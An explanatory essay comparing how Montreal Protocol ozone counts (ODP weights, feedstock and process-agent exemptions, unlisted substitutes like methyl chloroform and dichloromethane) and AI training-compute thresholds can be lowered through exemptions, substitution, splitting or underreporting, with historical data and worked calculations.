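# Gaming a Counted Quantity: Ozone Treaty Exemptions and AI Compute Limits

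## What is counted, and how can a count be gamed?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted on 16 September 1987, is an international treaty that limits how much of certain ozone-destroying chemicals each member country may make and use. Ozone is a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun. More recent rules on artificial intelligence count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Both counts stand in for something harder to measure, tonnes of gas for damage to the ozone layer and operations for what a model can do. Anyone who wants a lower count can therefore do less of the harmful thing, or do it in a form that the count leaves out. Few writers have compared the two systems in detail, so any parallel given here without a named author is an inference from the rules themselves.

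### The ozone count

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ozone Layer Protection Glossary* lists their common uses as refrigerants, solvents and foam-blowing agents. Halons are related compounds that contain bromine and put out fires extremely well. Infoplease's *II. Ozone Depletion* describes CFCs as stable, nonflammable, low in toxicity and cheap, which explains why industry used them so widely.

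Their stability also makes them dangerous. *Twenty Questions* (2022), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes how these gases destroy ozone. Most undergo little or no chemical loss in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so they build up there until the air carries them into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees their chlorine or bromine, which reacts with ozone and removes it. The reactions release the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The destruction ends only when the reactive gases return to the lower atmosphere, where rain and snow wash them out.

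Some gases destroy more ozone per tonne than others, so the treaty weights each gas by its ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the ozone that a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. *Annex A*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), contains the first list of controlled substances, the chemicals that the treaty counts. It lists five CFCs and three halons. CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have an ODP of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. The halons range from 3.0 to 10.0, so a tonne of halon-1301, the highest, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

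Two formulas turn factory and customs records into a national figure. In the current wording of UNEP's *Article 1* they are:

- production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock
- consumption = production + imports − exports

Under UNEP's *Article 3*, each country multiplies its tonnes of each gas by that gas's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and adds the results within each group of substances, giving totals in ODP-tonnes. CFCs and halons are in separate groups, so a country cannot offset extra halons by cutting CFCs. Feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical.

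Suppose a country makes 600 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, and its chemical plants use up 200 tonnes of the CFC-113 as feedstock. Deducting the feedstock leaves 300 tonnes of CFC-113. Production is then 600 × 1.0 + 300 × 0.8 = 840 ODP-tonnes. If the country also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 50 tonnes of CFC-11, its consumption is 840 + 100 − 50 = 890 ODP-tonnes. Consumption is thus calculated from production and trade, without measuring the gas in each refrigerator or spray can.

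Every term in the formulas reflects a choice, and some of the choices changed. The weights are set by the treaty and can lag behind the science. EPA's table *Class I Ozone-depleting Substances* lists the ODP of CFC-113 as 0.8 in the treaty and 1 in the World Meteorological Organization's 2006 assessment. With the 2006 value, the country above would have produced 900 ODP-tonnes.

The feedstock deduction also came after the treaty. The 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 1* subtracted only the amount destroyed, which would put the same country at 1,000 ODP-tonnes. The member countries (the Parties) agreed to leave feedstock out at their first meeting in May 1989, in UNEP's *Decision I/12B*. The London Amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), wrote the deduction into the treaty. The deduction rested on an assumption that factories lose only 0.5% of the feedstock they produce. Reimann, Western and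 colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical loss at 3.6% and the possible delay to the ozone layer's recovery at about seven years.

A cylinder of CFC-12 that crosses a border counts as an import, but the same gas inside a finished refrigerator does not, because the definition of a controlled substance excludes gas in manufactured products. Recycled gas does not count as production. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/12*, neither do insignificant quantities that form by accident or remain as trace impurities, although the decision urged countries to minimise these emissions. From the start, Article 3 closed one gap by barring countries from subtracting exports to non-member states after 1 January 1993. Otherwise, a country could have lowered its counted consumption by shipping gas to a place where no limit applied.

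The limits apply to each country's total over twelve months. The original version of UNEP's *Article 2* held CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It set similar limits on production, with some extra allowed to supply developing countries. Later agreements tightened the schedule to a full phase-out. Each government decides how to divide its total among companies. The United States issued production allowances, and its July 1992 rule, published in the Federal Register (1992), let firms trade allowable production with other member countries under certain conditions.

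Under the London Amendment, each government reports its country's production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year, and lists feedstock separately. The count therefore depends on what companies tell governments and what governments tell the treaty's secretariat.

The system has worked well by its stated aim. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported from the Parties' November meeting that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out under the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its greatest ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Polar weather also affects the hole's size in any one year, so the ranking is weaker evidence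 than the long decline in production.

### The computation count

The AI models these rules address are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A developer makes and uses a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large body of general data through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch, usually to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples or applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well the attempts score. In inference, the finished model is run to produce outputs for users.

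All the stages consume computation, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs for a week without pause performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer with 1,000 such chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁵. A common shortcut for estimating a language model's training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, this gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

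Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model, but rules differ on which operations count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to notify the government when training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

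Regulators count training operations as a proxy for risk. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute correlates with what a model can do, and through that with the risk it poses. The evidence comes from research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Heim also gave practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so precautions can begin early, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Cost also rises with compute, so a threshold keeps the burden away from small firms and academic researchers. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations costs about ten times as much as one trained with 10²⁵.

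This correlation is looser than the one between a gas and the ozone it destroys. ODP converts a tonne of gas into an estimate of the damage it does, but there is no similar conversion factor for a FLOP. An operation on useless data adds as much to the total as one on excellent data, and a better algorithm yields a more capable model from the same total. The lower American threshold for biological data worked a little like a weight, since each operation on that data counted a thousand times as much toward the reporting duty. Heim called the link between compute and risk perhaps the most controversial part of his case, and he recommended using compute thresholds to trigger closer evaluation, never as the sole basis for regulating a model.

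### Four ways to lower a count

A country or company can lower either count without reducing the harm by as much if it uses an exemption, switches to something unlisted, divides the activity, or fails to report it. The table applies each of these four methods to the country with 840 ODP-tonnes of production, under the rules as they stood in 1990, when only the original list was in force.

| Way | What the country does | New count (ODP-tonnes) | What still reaches the air |
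|---|---|---|---|
| Use an exemption | Records another 100 t of CFC-113 as feedstock | 760 | Losses from the chemical plant, or the whole 100 t if the record is false |
| Switch to something unlisted | Replaces its 300 t of non-feedstock CFC-113 with methyl chloroform, another chlorine-containing solvent | 600 | Methyl chloroform, which also carries chlorine to the stratosphere |
| Divide the activity | Makes its CFC-11 in two factories instead of one | 840 | The same CFC-11 as before |
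| Fail to report | Leaves 100 t of CFC-11 out of its return | 740 | The same CFC-11 as before |

Methyl chloroform shows why the words "without lowering the harm to match" matter. A substitute may do less damage than the gas it replaces but still do some, which the count leaves out. The London Amendment added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical, to the controlled list, with limits that began in 1993 and 1995 respectively.

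Each of these methods has a counterpart in AI. If a rule leaves out computation for research experiments, a developer has a reason to describe ambiguous runs as experiments. If it counts only pre-training, a developer can put more effort into post-training, or have the finished model use more computation to answer each question. Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, is also a switch to something unlisted, because the student benefits from computation that may be counted toward the teacher or not counted. A developer can also divide one training effort of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into two stages of 7.5 × 10²⁴, each below the European threshold if a regulator treats them as separate. This is called run-splitting or compute structuring. Finally, a developer can understate the total.

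Heim argued that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less computation generally ends up with a weaker and so less risky model. He limited this claim to cases where the architecture and algorithm stay the same, and he noted that algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed for a given performance over time. The argument is convincing for a developer who really does use less computation, but it is much weaker against the four ways above, which mostly move computation to another category, spread it across several categories or leave it unreported. How much capability a developer keeps by doing this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between post-training, inference and distillation.

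### Avoidance, evasion and unplanned displacement

The four ways describe what happens to the number, whether or not anybody broke a rule. Lawful avoidance means arranging an activity so that it falls outside the count as the rule defines it. The country that replaced CFC-113 with methyl chloroform in 1990 complied with the treaty. Evasion means breaking the rule, for instance by recording a solvent as feedstock or leaving production off a return.

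A plant can legitimately deduct a tonne that it uses up as feedstock, but the deduction is false if the plant records the tonne as feedstock and sells it as a cleaning fluid. Failure to report can also be a mistake. The US rule of 1992 included a requirement for companies that had produced controlled substances as by-products (chemicals formed unintentionally while making another) and had neither destroyed them with the best available technology nor reported them. Some of those companies may not have thought of themselves as producers.

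Displacement, a shift of activity from what a rule counts to what it does not, can also happen without any intent to evade the rule. Reimann and colleagues found that the reported use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly because of demand for polymers. Polyvinylidene fluoride, a plastic used in electric-car batteries, is made from a controlled gas called HCFC-142b. Battery makers who buy the plastic are not trying to evade an ozone limit, but their demand increases a use that the limit leaves out. Similarly, AI developers have put more computation into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference because these improve results, and they would have had reason to do so without any regulation.

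Evasion calls for inspection and penalties. Avoidance and unplanned displacement require a change in the rule, and in unplanned displacement there is nobody to punish. The three are hard to tell apart from the numbers alone, because a gap between reports and reality looks much the same whatever caused it. CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly after 2012 (Shrestha, 2019, *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer*), although the worldwide ban on production for emissive uses had applied since 2010. At the November 2026 meeting, delegates were still discussing a mismatch between reported emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that arises mostly as a by-product, and estimates from air measurements. Such a mismatch can come from concealment, poor estimates of factory losses, or a source nobody had thought to list.

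### A cap and a threshold

The ozone treaty and most AI rules set different kinds of limits, which affects every comparison between the two systems. The treaty sets a cap, a total that a country may not exceed in a year. Most AI rules set a threshold for each model, above which the developer has extra duties. The developer may continue training past the threshold as long as it meets those duties.

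Dividing production among more factories therefore did not lower the count for the country in the table. Ten factories that each make 90 tonnes of CFC-11 add 900 ODP-tonnes to the national total, as would one factory making all 900 tonnes. Under the original Article 2, small producer countries could transfer production to one another only if their combined output stayed within their combined limits. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but none reaches the European threshold. Unlike caps, thresholds reward division, and a developer has the strongest reason to reduce its count when a model would otherwise fall just above the threshold.

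The rewards also differ. A chemical company that games a cap can sell more gas. A developer that games a threshold avoids notifications, tests or other duties, so its gain is limited to the burden of those duties. If they are light, few developers will bother to reorganise their training to escape them. A rule that prohibited training above some level would create an incentive much more like the chemical company's.

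The distinction is not exact, because the ozone treaty also has a threshold. Under the London Amendment, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person could delay its cuts for ten years. The two counts also cover different periods. A country's ozone total resets to zero every twelve months, whereas the European count accumulates for each model, so a regulator has to decide when a heavily modified model becomes a new one and its count restarts.

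## What happened to the chemicals left off the first ozone list?

The 1987 list covered eight chemicals, but others also carried chlorine or bromine to the stratosphere. Factories made hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year of methyl chloroform, a cheap solvent. They made carbon tetrachloride mainly as a raw material for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are closely related to CFCs, but their molecules also contain hydrogen. The Parties put limits on all of these between 1990 and 1992.

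Some of these gases do less damage than CFCs because they contain hydrogen. Hydroxyl, a reactive molecule in the lower atmosphere, attacks the bond between carbon and hydrogen, so it destroys much of the HCFCs and methyl chloroform before they reach the stratosphere. CFCs and carbon tetrachloride have no such bond, so most of what factories release reaches it.

| Chemical | Main uses around 1989 | ODP in the treaty | When the Parties added it | End date, developed countries | End date, developing countries |
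|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | Making CFCs; some pesticides, solvents and grain fumigants | 1.1 | London, 1990 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal and electronics; adhesives; aerosols | 0.1 | London, 1990 | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Refrigeration and air conditioning; later insulating foam | 0.055 (HCFC-22), 0.11 (HCFC-141b), 0.065 (HCFC-142b) | London, 1990, for reporting only; Copenhagen, 1992, for limits | 2020, with small servicing needs until 2030 | 2040 |

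The International Energy Agency's summary *Montreal Protocol* gives the London agreement's original end dates as 2000 for carbon tetrachloride and 2005 for methyl chloroform. Later meetings moved both to the earlier dates listed in *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, from SARDC, a southern African research centre. The carbon tetrachloride limit does not cover carbon tetrachloride used as feedstock.

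### Why negotiators left them out

Documents from the years around the 1987 talks suggest a different reason for each chemical.

Scientists already knew that methyl chloroform might harm ozone. In February 1979, researchers, industry representatives and regulators met in Washington to discuss it, and ten of the sixteen papers in EPA's *Conference on Methyl Chloroform and Other Halocarbon Pollutants* dealt with atmospheric chemistry and ozone depletion. The gas looked like a minor contributor because it does not last long in the air. *Methylchloroform*, a study from the Oregon Graduate Center, estimated that it would supply less than 15% of the man-made chlorine in the lower atmosphere. But in May 1989 a British environment minister, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that although the chemical was much less damaging than the CFCs, the world made more of it than of any single CFC (*Methyl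 chloroform and carbon*, Hansard).

Carbon tetrachloride was left off the list even though a tonne of it destroys about as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. It was used mainly as feedstock, and many countries had already banned most of its other uses because it is toxic. The United States, Europe and Japan held its non-feedstock uses to between 3% and 9% of production. A cap on CFCs, which are made from carbon tetrachloride, would also reduce demand for it, so negotiators may have expected it to decline without a limit of its own. They had a clearer reason to leave out the HCFCs, which industry hoped to sell in place of CFCs.

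New science soon weakened the case for leaving these chemicals out. The 1987 limits rested on a prediction that ozone would eventually thin after decades of growth in CFCs and halons, and the models behind it omitted reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), from a working group that met in Nairobi, includes a synthesis of four expert panels' findings. The panels attributed the Antarctic ozone hole primarily to chlorine and bromine compounds, and most of the chlorine was man-made. Large losses over Antarctica had begun in the late 1970s, when the air held between 1.5 and 2 parts of chlorine per billion. By 1989 it held about 3. Closing the hole required bringing total chlorine back below 2 parts per billion, so a low ozone-depletion potential (ODP) was now a poor reason to ignore a gas made in very large amounts.

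The panels also estimated how much the omitted chemicals could add to chlorine in the air. With the 1987 treaty unchanged, they projected about 8 parts of chlorine per billion in 2050. A full phase-out of CFCs would lower this to about 6 if methyl chloroform stayed uncontrolled, and to about 4.5 if countries froze methyl chloroform at its 1986 level. Phasing out CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride together would lower it to about 3.5. Freezing methyl chloroform alongside a CFC phase-out would therefore avoid about 1.5 parts per billion, half the chlorine then in the air. The projection assumed that uncontrolled emissions of methyl chloroform would grow by 3% a year until 2050. That was close to the growth in production before 1987, but the trend might not have continued for 60 years.

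### The argument over listing

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, opened the Nairobi meeting by asking governments to list methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride and to set dates for ending both. Several delegations wanted to phase out carbon tetrachloride by 1995 or 2000, except for its use as feedstock. Delegations were more divided on methyl chloroform. One wanted to stop production and consumption in 1992, and several others proposed 1995 or 2000. Another group preferred a freeze in 1991 and a decision on cuts in 1994. Some delegations wanted no reduction until more in-depth studies were available, and some of these took the same view of carbon tetrachloride. The minutes do not identify the countries.

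The case for delay rested mostly on cost. Methyl chloroform was cheap, effective and relatively safe to handle, and the panels noted that it mattered most to small firms. But they also found that substitutes already existed for each of its three major uses and that cuts of 90% to 95% looked feasible. Developing countries objected to the whole programme, arguing that CFC substitutes cost much more than CFCs and that the countries least responsible for the damage would feel the extra cost most.

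Delegates also disagreed about how to write a list that would not need constant additions. Tolba had proposed to control every other CFC with an ODP above 0.1. The chairman explained that the aim was to close loopholes, since manufacturers could develop harmful CFCs that the treaty did not name. Several delegations preferred to control all fully halogenated CFCs (those with no hydrogen) as a class, and several suggested controlling every chemical with an ODP above 0.01, with exceptions for critical uses. Others wanted each chemical named in an annex. The London Amendment named ten more CFCs and gave each a provisional ODP of 1.0, which UNEP's *Proposed Adjustments and Amendments to the Control Measures of the Montreal Protocol* (1990) described as arbitrary.

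Positions on methyl chloroform moved quickly in the last weeks before the London meeting. On 20 June 1990 UNEP proposed to freeze it in 1993 and halve it by 2000, with a non-binding commitment to end it by 2010. Five days later, according to Hansard (1990), a British minister told Parliament that the European Community wanted cuts of 25% by 1994 and 50% by 2000. The London meeting went beyond both proposals and agreed on a full phase-out by 2005.

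The same UNEP note recommended measuring cuts in methyl chloroform from 1989 instead of 1986 because production had grown considerably in between, and the Parties agreed. In the three main industrial regions, production was 18% higher in 1989 than in 1986, so the later base year allowed about 108,000 more tonnes a year under the freeze. UNEP presented the choice as a precedent for using the year before the decision as the base year for any future control. Recent data are easier to collect, but this rule also rewards countries that expand production of an unlisted chemical while governments discuss listing it.

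### Did methyl chloroform replace CFC-113?

Both chemicals were solvents. Factories used CFC-113 to clean electronic circuits and precision parts, and methyl chloroform to degrease metal and do some of the same cleaning. Limiting only CFC-113 gave buyers a reason to switch to methyl chloroform. If they did, methyl chloroform production should have risen while CFC-113 production fell.

Hansard's *Ozone depleting chemicals* gives industry figures for methyl chloroform in western Europe, the United States and Japan. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* covers CFC-113, using a survey that the manufacturers ran. The table rounds both sets of figures to the nearest thousand tonnes.

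| Year | Methyl chloroform (thousand t) | CFC-113 (thousand t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 588 | 187 |
| 1986 | 609 | 197 |
| 1987 | 627 | 226 |
| 1988 | 678 | 247 |
| 1989 | 717 | 251 |

Methyl chloroform production grew by about 3% a year before the treaty existed and by about 7% a year between 1987 and 1989. If the earlier rate had continued, production in 1989 would have been about 669,000 tonnes, so that rate does not explain roughly 48,000 tonnes of the actual figure.

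Substitution for CFC-113 can explain at most part of the rise in methyl chloroform, because CFC-113 also rose, by 25,000 tonnes, over the same two years, and the first CFC limit did not take effect until July 1989. Rising demand for solvents, especially from electronics makers, fits both increases better. Some firms may have chosen methyl chloroform in 1988 because they expected CFC-113 to become scarce, but total production figures do not distinguish their purchases from those of new customers.

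Air measurements do not show a surge either. In *Source Gases*, Fraser, Harriss and colleagues reported that methyl chloroform rose by 3.7% in 1989, slightly less than the 4.0% for 1987. They suggested that hydroxyl might have become more abundant and removed more of the gas. That would reconcile slower growth with higher production, but it assumes that the production figures and the instrument calibration were both right.

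The years after 1989 provide a sharper test, because CFC-113 production fell from 252,000 tonnes in 1989 to 175,000 in 1990 and 108,000 in 1992. If methyl chloroform had taken over much of that market, its emissions should have climbed through the early 1990s. Its concentration peaked in 1992, however, and a rough calculation suggests that emissions had fallen. In 1989 the air held about 135 parts per trillion, and the gas lasts about 4.8 years on average, so natural removal took away about 28 parts a year (135 ÷ 4.8). The concentration was still rising by about 5 parts a year, so emissions were adding about 33. At the 1992 peak, emissions only matched removal. The concentration by then can hardly have passed 150, so removal and emissions were each probably no more than 31 parts a year. Emissions in 1992 were therefore roughly 5% to 15% below their 1989 level, provided that hydroxyl stayed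 about the same.

This allows for a brief rise in 1990 but rules out a large and lasting move from CFC-113 to methyl chloroform. The 1989 panels had found no universal replacement for CFC-113 and expected users to move to water-based cleaning, alcohols, terpenes (plant-derived solvents), and manufacturing processes that need no cleaning. Most of these could replace methyl chloroform as well. After London, a firm redesigning its cleaning line also knew that methyl chloroform would soon face limits, so it had little reason to switch to it.

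### A gap and an improvement

Suppose that in 1988 a country's factories replace 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 with 1,000 tonnes of methyl chloroform. Under the treaty's weights, the harm falls from 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 ODP-tonnes to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, a reduction of 87.5%. The recorded reduction is 100%, because methyl chloroform is not on the first list and so counts as zero.

Replacing 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 with the same amount of methyl chloroform cuts ozone damage by 700 ODP-tonnes but leaves 100 uncounted. Forbidding the substitution would have kept the worse chemical in use. Ignoring the uncounted damage would have been harmless for one factory, but methyl chloroform production of about 700,000 tonnes a year amounts to 70,000 ODP-tonnes that no government had to report. Factories could also use more methyl chloroform than the CFC-113 it replaced. At 8,000 tonnes, it would do as much damage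 as the original 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113, and the count would still be zero.

ODP also doesn't show when the damage happens. It adds up all the ozone a gas destroys over its life in the air, which is many decades for CFC-113 and a few years for methyl chloroform. The 1989 panels estimated that methyl chloroform was contributing about as much to ozone loss at the time as CFC-11 or CFC-12, since much of the damage from the two CFCs was still to come. Replacing CFC-113 with methyl chloroform therefore reduced the eventual damage by far more than the damage over the next few years.

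### HCFCs as the accepted interim substitute

HCFCs replaced CFCs on a much larger scale, and governments knowingly accepted this. The 1989 panels reported an industry projection for 2000 in which HCFCs would take up to 30% of the CFC market and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, another 10%. Changes in products and processes would cover the remaining 60%. The panels considered HCFCs and HFCs essential for early cuts, although they expected both to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

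The projection held up well. In the AFEAS survey, production of the five original CFCs fell from 1.06 million tonnes in 1987 to 36,000 in 2000. Over the same period, HCFC-22, already a common refrigerant, rose from 173,000 to 244,000 tonnes, and HCFC-141b, which foam makers adopted in place of CFC-11, rose from zero to 134,000. The increase in all surveyed HCFCs equaled about 23% of the 1987 CFC tonnage, and production of HFC-134a equaled another 12%. The treaty did not cause the whole increase, because HCFC-22 had been growing since at least 1970. The survey also omits some producers, mainly in developing countries. *Short-Lived Compounds*, a review from the late 1990s, estimated unsurveyed HCFC-22 production at up to 10% of the reported total.

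The saving is much larger in ODP-tonnes. With the treaty's weights applied to the AFEAS figures, CFC production fell by about 976,000 ODP-tonnes between 1987 and 2000, while HCFC production rose by about 21,000, offsetting only about 2% of that drop. Some of the saving came from the substitutes' lower ozone-depleting potential and some from users who needed no fluorocarbon at all.

In London the Parties placed HCFCs in a separate annex of "transitional substances" and required countries to report them but not to limit them, although UNEP had proposed a binding end date of 2040. The Copenhagen meeting of 1992 added a cap on consumption in developed countries, to start in 1996. Each country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, measured in ODP-tonnes. The Parties reduced the 3.1% to 2.8% in 1995. The cap therefore allowed limited substitution of HCFCs for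 CFCs, and it was to be cut by 35% by 2004, 65% by 2010 and 90% by 2015. It did not cover production, so a country could go on making HCFCs for export until the Parties agreed on a production limit in 1999.

Among the surveyed companies, HCFC production levelled off at between 420,000 and 435,000 tonnes a year from 1996, when the cap began. HCFC-22 production peaked that year at 271,000 tonnes. The world total kept rising as developing countries expanded production for air conditioners and foam. One delegation in Nairobi had foreseen the problem and asked that developing countries be allowed to go straight to a lasting technology, since factories would have to replace any intermediate one. Many countries adopted an intermediate technology anyway. In 2007 the Parties brought the developing countries' freeze forward from 2016 to 2013 and tightened the later cuts. The chlorine that HCFCs add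 to the air peaked around 2021, almost three decades after Copenhagen.

### How quickly methyl chloroform left the air

Methyl chloroform lasts 4.8 years in the air, so its concentration halves about every 3.3 years once emissions stop. Developed countries stopped most production at the end of 1995, and by 1998–99 NOAA was measuring less than half the 1992 peak. This fall was the main reason that total effective chlorine, which combines chlorine and bromine by their effect on ozone, was declining by about 1% a year. CFC-12 was still increasing because developing countries could still make it and old equipment kept releasing it.

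Methyl chloroform had looked unimportant in the 1980s because it stays in the atmosphere only a short time, but this made it the most useful chemical to remove in the 1990s. The panels had estimated in 1989 that each further year of CFC emissions at the existing rate would delay the return to 2 parts of chlorine per billion by about five years, whereas chlorine from methyl chloroform would drop soon after emissions ended. An omission from the list is therefore easiest to correct when the missing chemical is short-lived. Three years without limits on a CFC would have left chlorine in the air for most of a century.

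The gain could happen only once, and the decline in total chlorine slowed as methyl chloroform approached zero in the early 2000s. The emissions record is also imperfect. In *The history of methyl chloroform emissions*, McCulloch and Midgley (2001) reconstructed production from 1951 to 2000 and calculated the concentrations that should have followed. These differed significantly from the measured concentrations, particularly in the later years, so their figures for either emissions or removal from the atmosphere were partly wrong.

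### The short-lived gases that remain unlisted

Dichloromethane, a solvent used in paint stripping, metal cleaning and drug manufacture, contains chlorine and lasts about six months in the air. The Parties have never listed it or other chlorinated gases with similar or shorter lifetimes. Scientists long thought such gases broke down too soon to matter. *The Atmospheric Fate and Impact of Hydrochlorofluorocarbons and Chlorinated Solvents* (1996) concluded that chlorinated solvents other than methyl chloroform made a small or insignificant contribution to ozone depletion. The earlier debate over methyl chloroform had also weighed a small effect per tonne against a large and growing tonnage.

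*Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*, published in 2021, used air measurements to estimate that Chinese emissions rose from about 230,000 tonnes in 2011 to about 630,000 in 2019. Dichloromethane makes up about 70% of the short-lived chlorinated gas that reaches the stratosphere intact. It depletes more ozone when released in East or South Asia, where strong storms lift surface air quickly and give the gas less time to break down. Its ODP therefore ranges from roughly 0.01 to 0.02 depending on where it is released, whereas the treaty gives each listed chemical one fixed weight. The 0.01 threshold that several delegations proposed in 1989 would have made dichloromethane a borderline case for control.

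It is unclear how much of the growth comes from use shifting from listed chemicals to unlisted ones. Manufacturers also use dichloromethane to make HFC-32, a refrigerant that has replaced the listed gas HCFC-22 in many air conditioners, so the phase-out of HCFC-22 probably adds some demand for dichloromethane, which is unlisted. But most of the solvent uses are older than the treaty and have grown with the industries that rely on them.

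Hossaini, Chipperfield and colleagues (2017), in *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane*, used an atmospheric model to estimate dichloromethane's effect on ozone. They found that the effect was modest but much larger than a decade earlier. If concentrations stayed at mid-2010s levels, Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level about five years later than without the gas. If concentrations kept growing at their average 2004–2014 rate, the delay would be about 30 years. The larger figure assumes decades of uninterrupted growth, so it is more a warning about the trend than a forecast. Because the gas disappears within months, limiting it would bring results even faster than limiting methyl chloroform did.

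## What did exempting feedstocks and process agents cost?

Dichloromethane isn't counted under the ozone treaty because the Parties never listed it. Carbon tetrachloride has been listed since 1990, but the feedstock deduction lets factories make as much of it as they like for producing other chemicals. A narrower exemption covers process agents, which aid an industrial reaction without becoming part of the product. The Parties granted both exemptions on the understanding that very little gas would escape.

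### Why feedstock counts as zero

To make the non-stick plastic PTFE, a factory heats HCFC-22 until its molecules join in pairs and give off hydrogen chloride, then links the resulting tetrafluoroethylene into long chains. The reaction destroys the HCFC-22, so it cannot carry chlorine to the stratosphere. If the treaty had counted HCFC-22 used this way, a cap designed for refrigerants and solvents would also have limited plastics, with no benefit to the ozone layer.

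Negotiators knew about such uses before they signed the treaty. In *Ozone Governance and Feedstocks* (2026), Ferris, a lawyer at the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an environmental organisation, traced the exemptions to a working-group report of May 1987. The group noted that manufacturers also used HCFC-22, and to a lesser extent CFC-113, as chemical intermediates, so not all of the output reached the atmosphere. The deduction the Parties adopted in 1989 and 1990 went further, because it removes the whole of each tonne used this way from the count, including whatever escapes before the reaction.

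The amended treaty deducts the amount "entirely used as feedstock", but no plant converts all of its feedstock. Decision IV/12 of 1992 therefore excluded "insignificant quantities" from accidental production, unreacted feedstock or process agents, whether they remained in a product as trace impurities or escaped during manufacture or handling. The decision did not define "insignificant" with a figure, so a plant that lost 0.1% of its feedstock and a plant that lost 5% could both claim the exemption. It also urged countries to minimise these emissions, but set no limit on them.

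Ferris distinguished between exempting a chemical and excluding it. An excluded chemical would fall outside the treaty. Feedstocks are still controlled substances that countries must report, so the Parties could restrict them without adding anything to the treaty's list of controlled substances.

### Tighter rules for process agents

A process agent comes out of the reaction unchanged. Chlorine manufacturers, for example, have used carbon tetrachloride to remove nitrogen trichloride, an explosive impurity, from their product. The argument for deducting feedstock is that the reaction uses it up, which is not true of a process agent. If a plant has to top up its supply each year, the missing chemical has escaped, left with the product or gone to a destruction unit.

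According to Ferris, the Parties began to treat process agents differently from feedstocks with the 1992 decision. They commissioned technical studies and then, in Cairo in 1998, adopted caps and emission controls. The rules include a table of approved uses, which the Parties have revised several times. A second table limits how much of the chemicals individual countries may add to these processes each year and how much may escape. A country that stays within its limits can leave the quantity it uses this way out of its production figure.

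A chemical company can use a process agent only if its process is on the treaty's list, and its country must stay within an emission limit. Neither condition applies to feedstock users. Reimann and colleagues attributed the delay in ozone recovery to feedstocks, chemical intermediates and by-products, and did not model emissions from process agents.

### How 0.5% became 3.6%

The low estimate of feedstock losses came from the treaty's technical advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which in 1994 put emissions from existing well-designed and well-managed plants at about 0.5% of production. The panel also expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. Most carbon tetrachloride then went into making CFC-11 and CFC-12, which developed countries were about to stop producing, and nobody expected other ozone-depleting chemicals to become important feedstocks.

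Both parts of that estimate had weaknesses. The 0.5% described good plants, but people came to use it for all plants. The forecast depended on chemical companies finding no large new uses for the old molecules.

The problem first became clear with carbon tetrachloride. After 2010, when the ban on emissive uses covered every country, air measurements still implied emissions of several tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Estimated losses of 0.5%, accidental production in the plastics industry and seepage from old landfills were together too small to explain this. Researchers eventually raised their estimate of the loss rate to 4.3% of production, with about 2 percentage points from making the chemical and 2.3 from using it.

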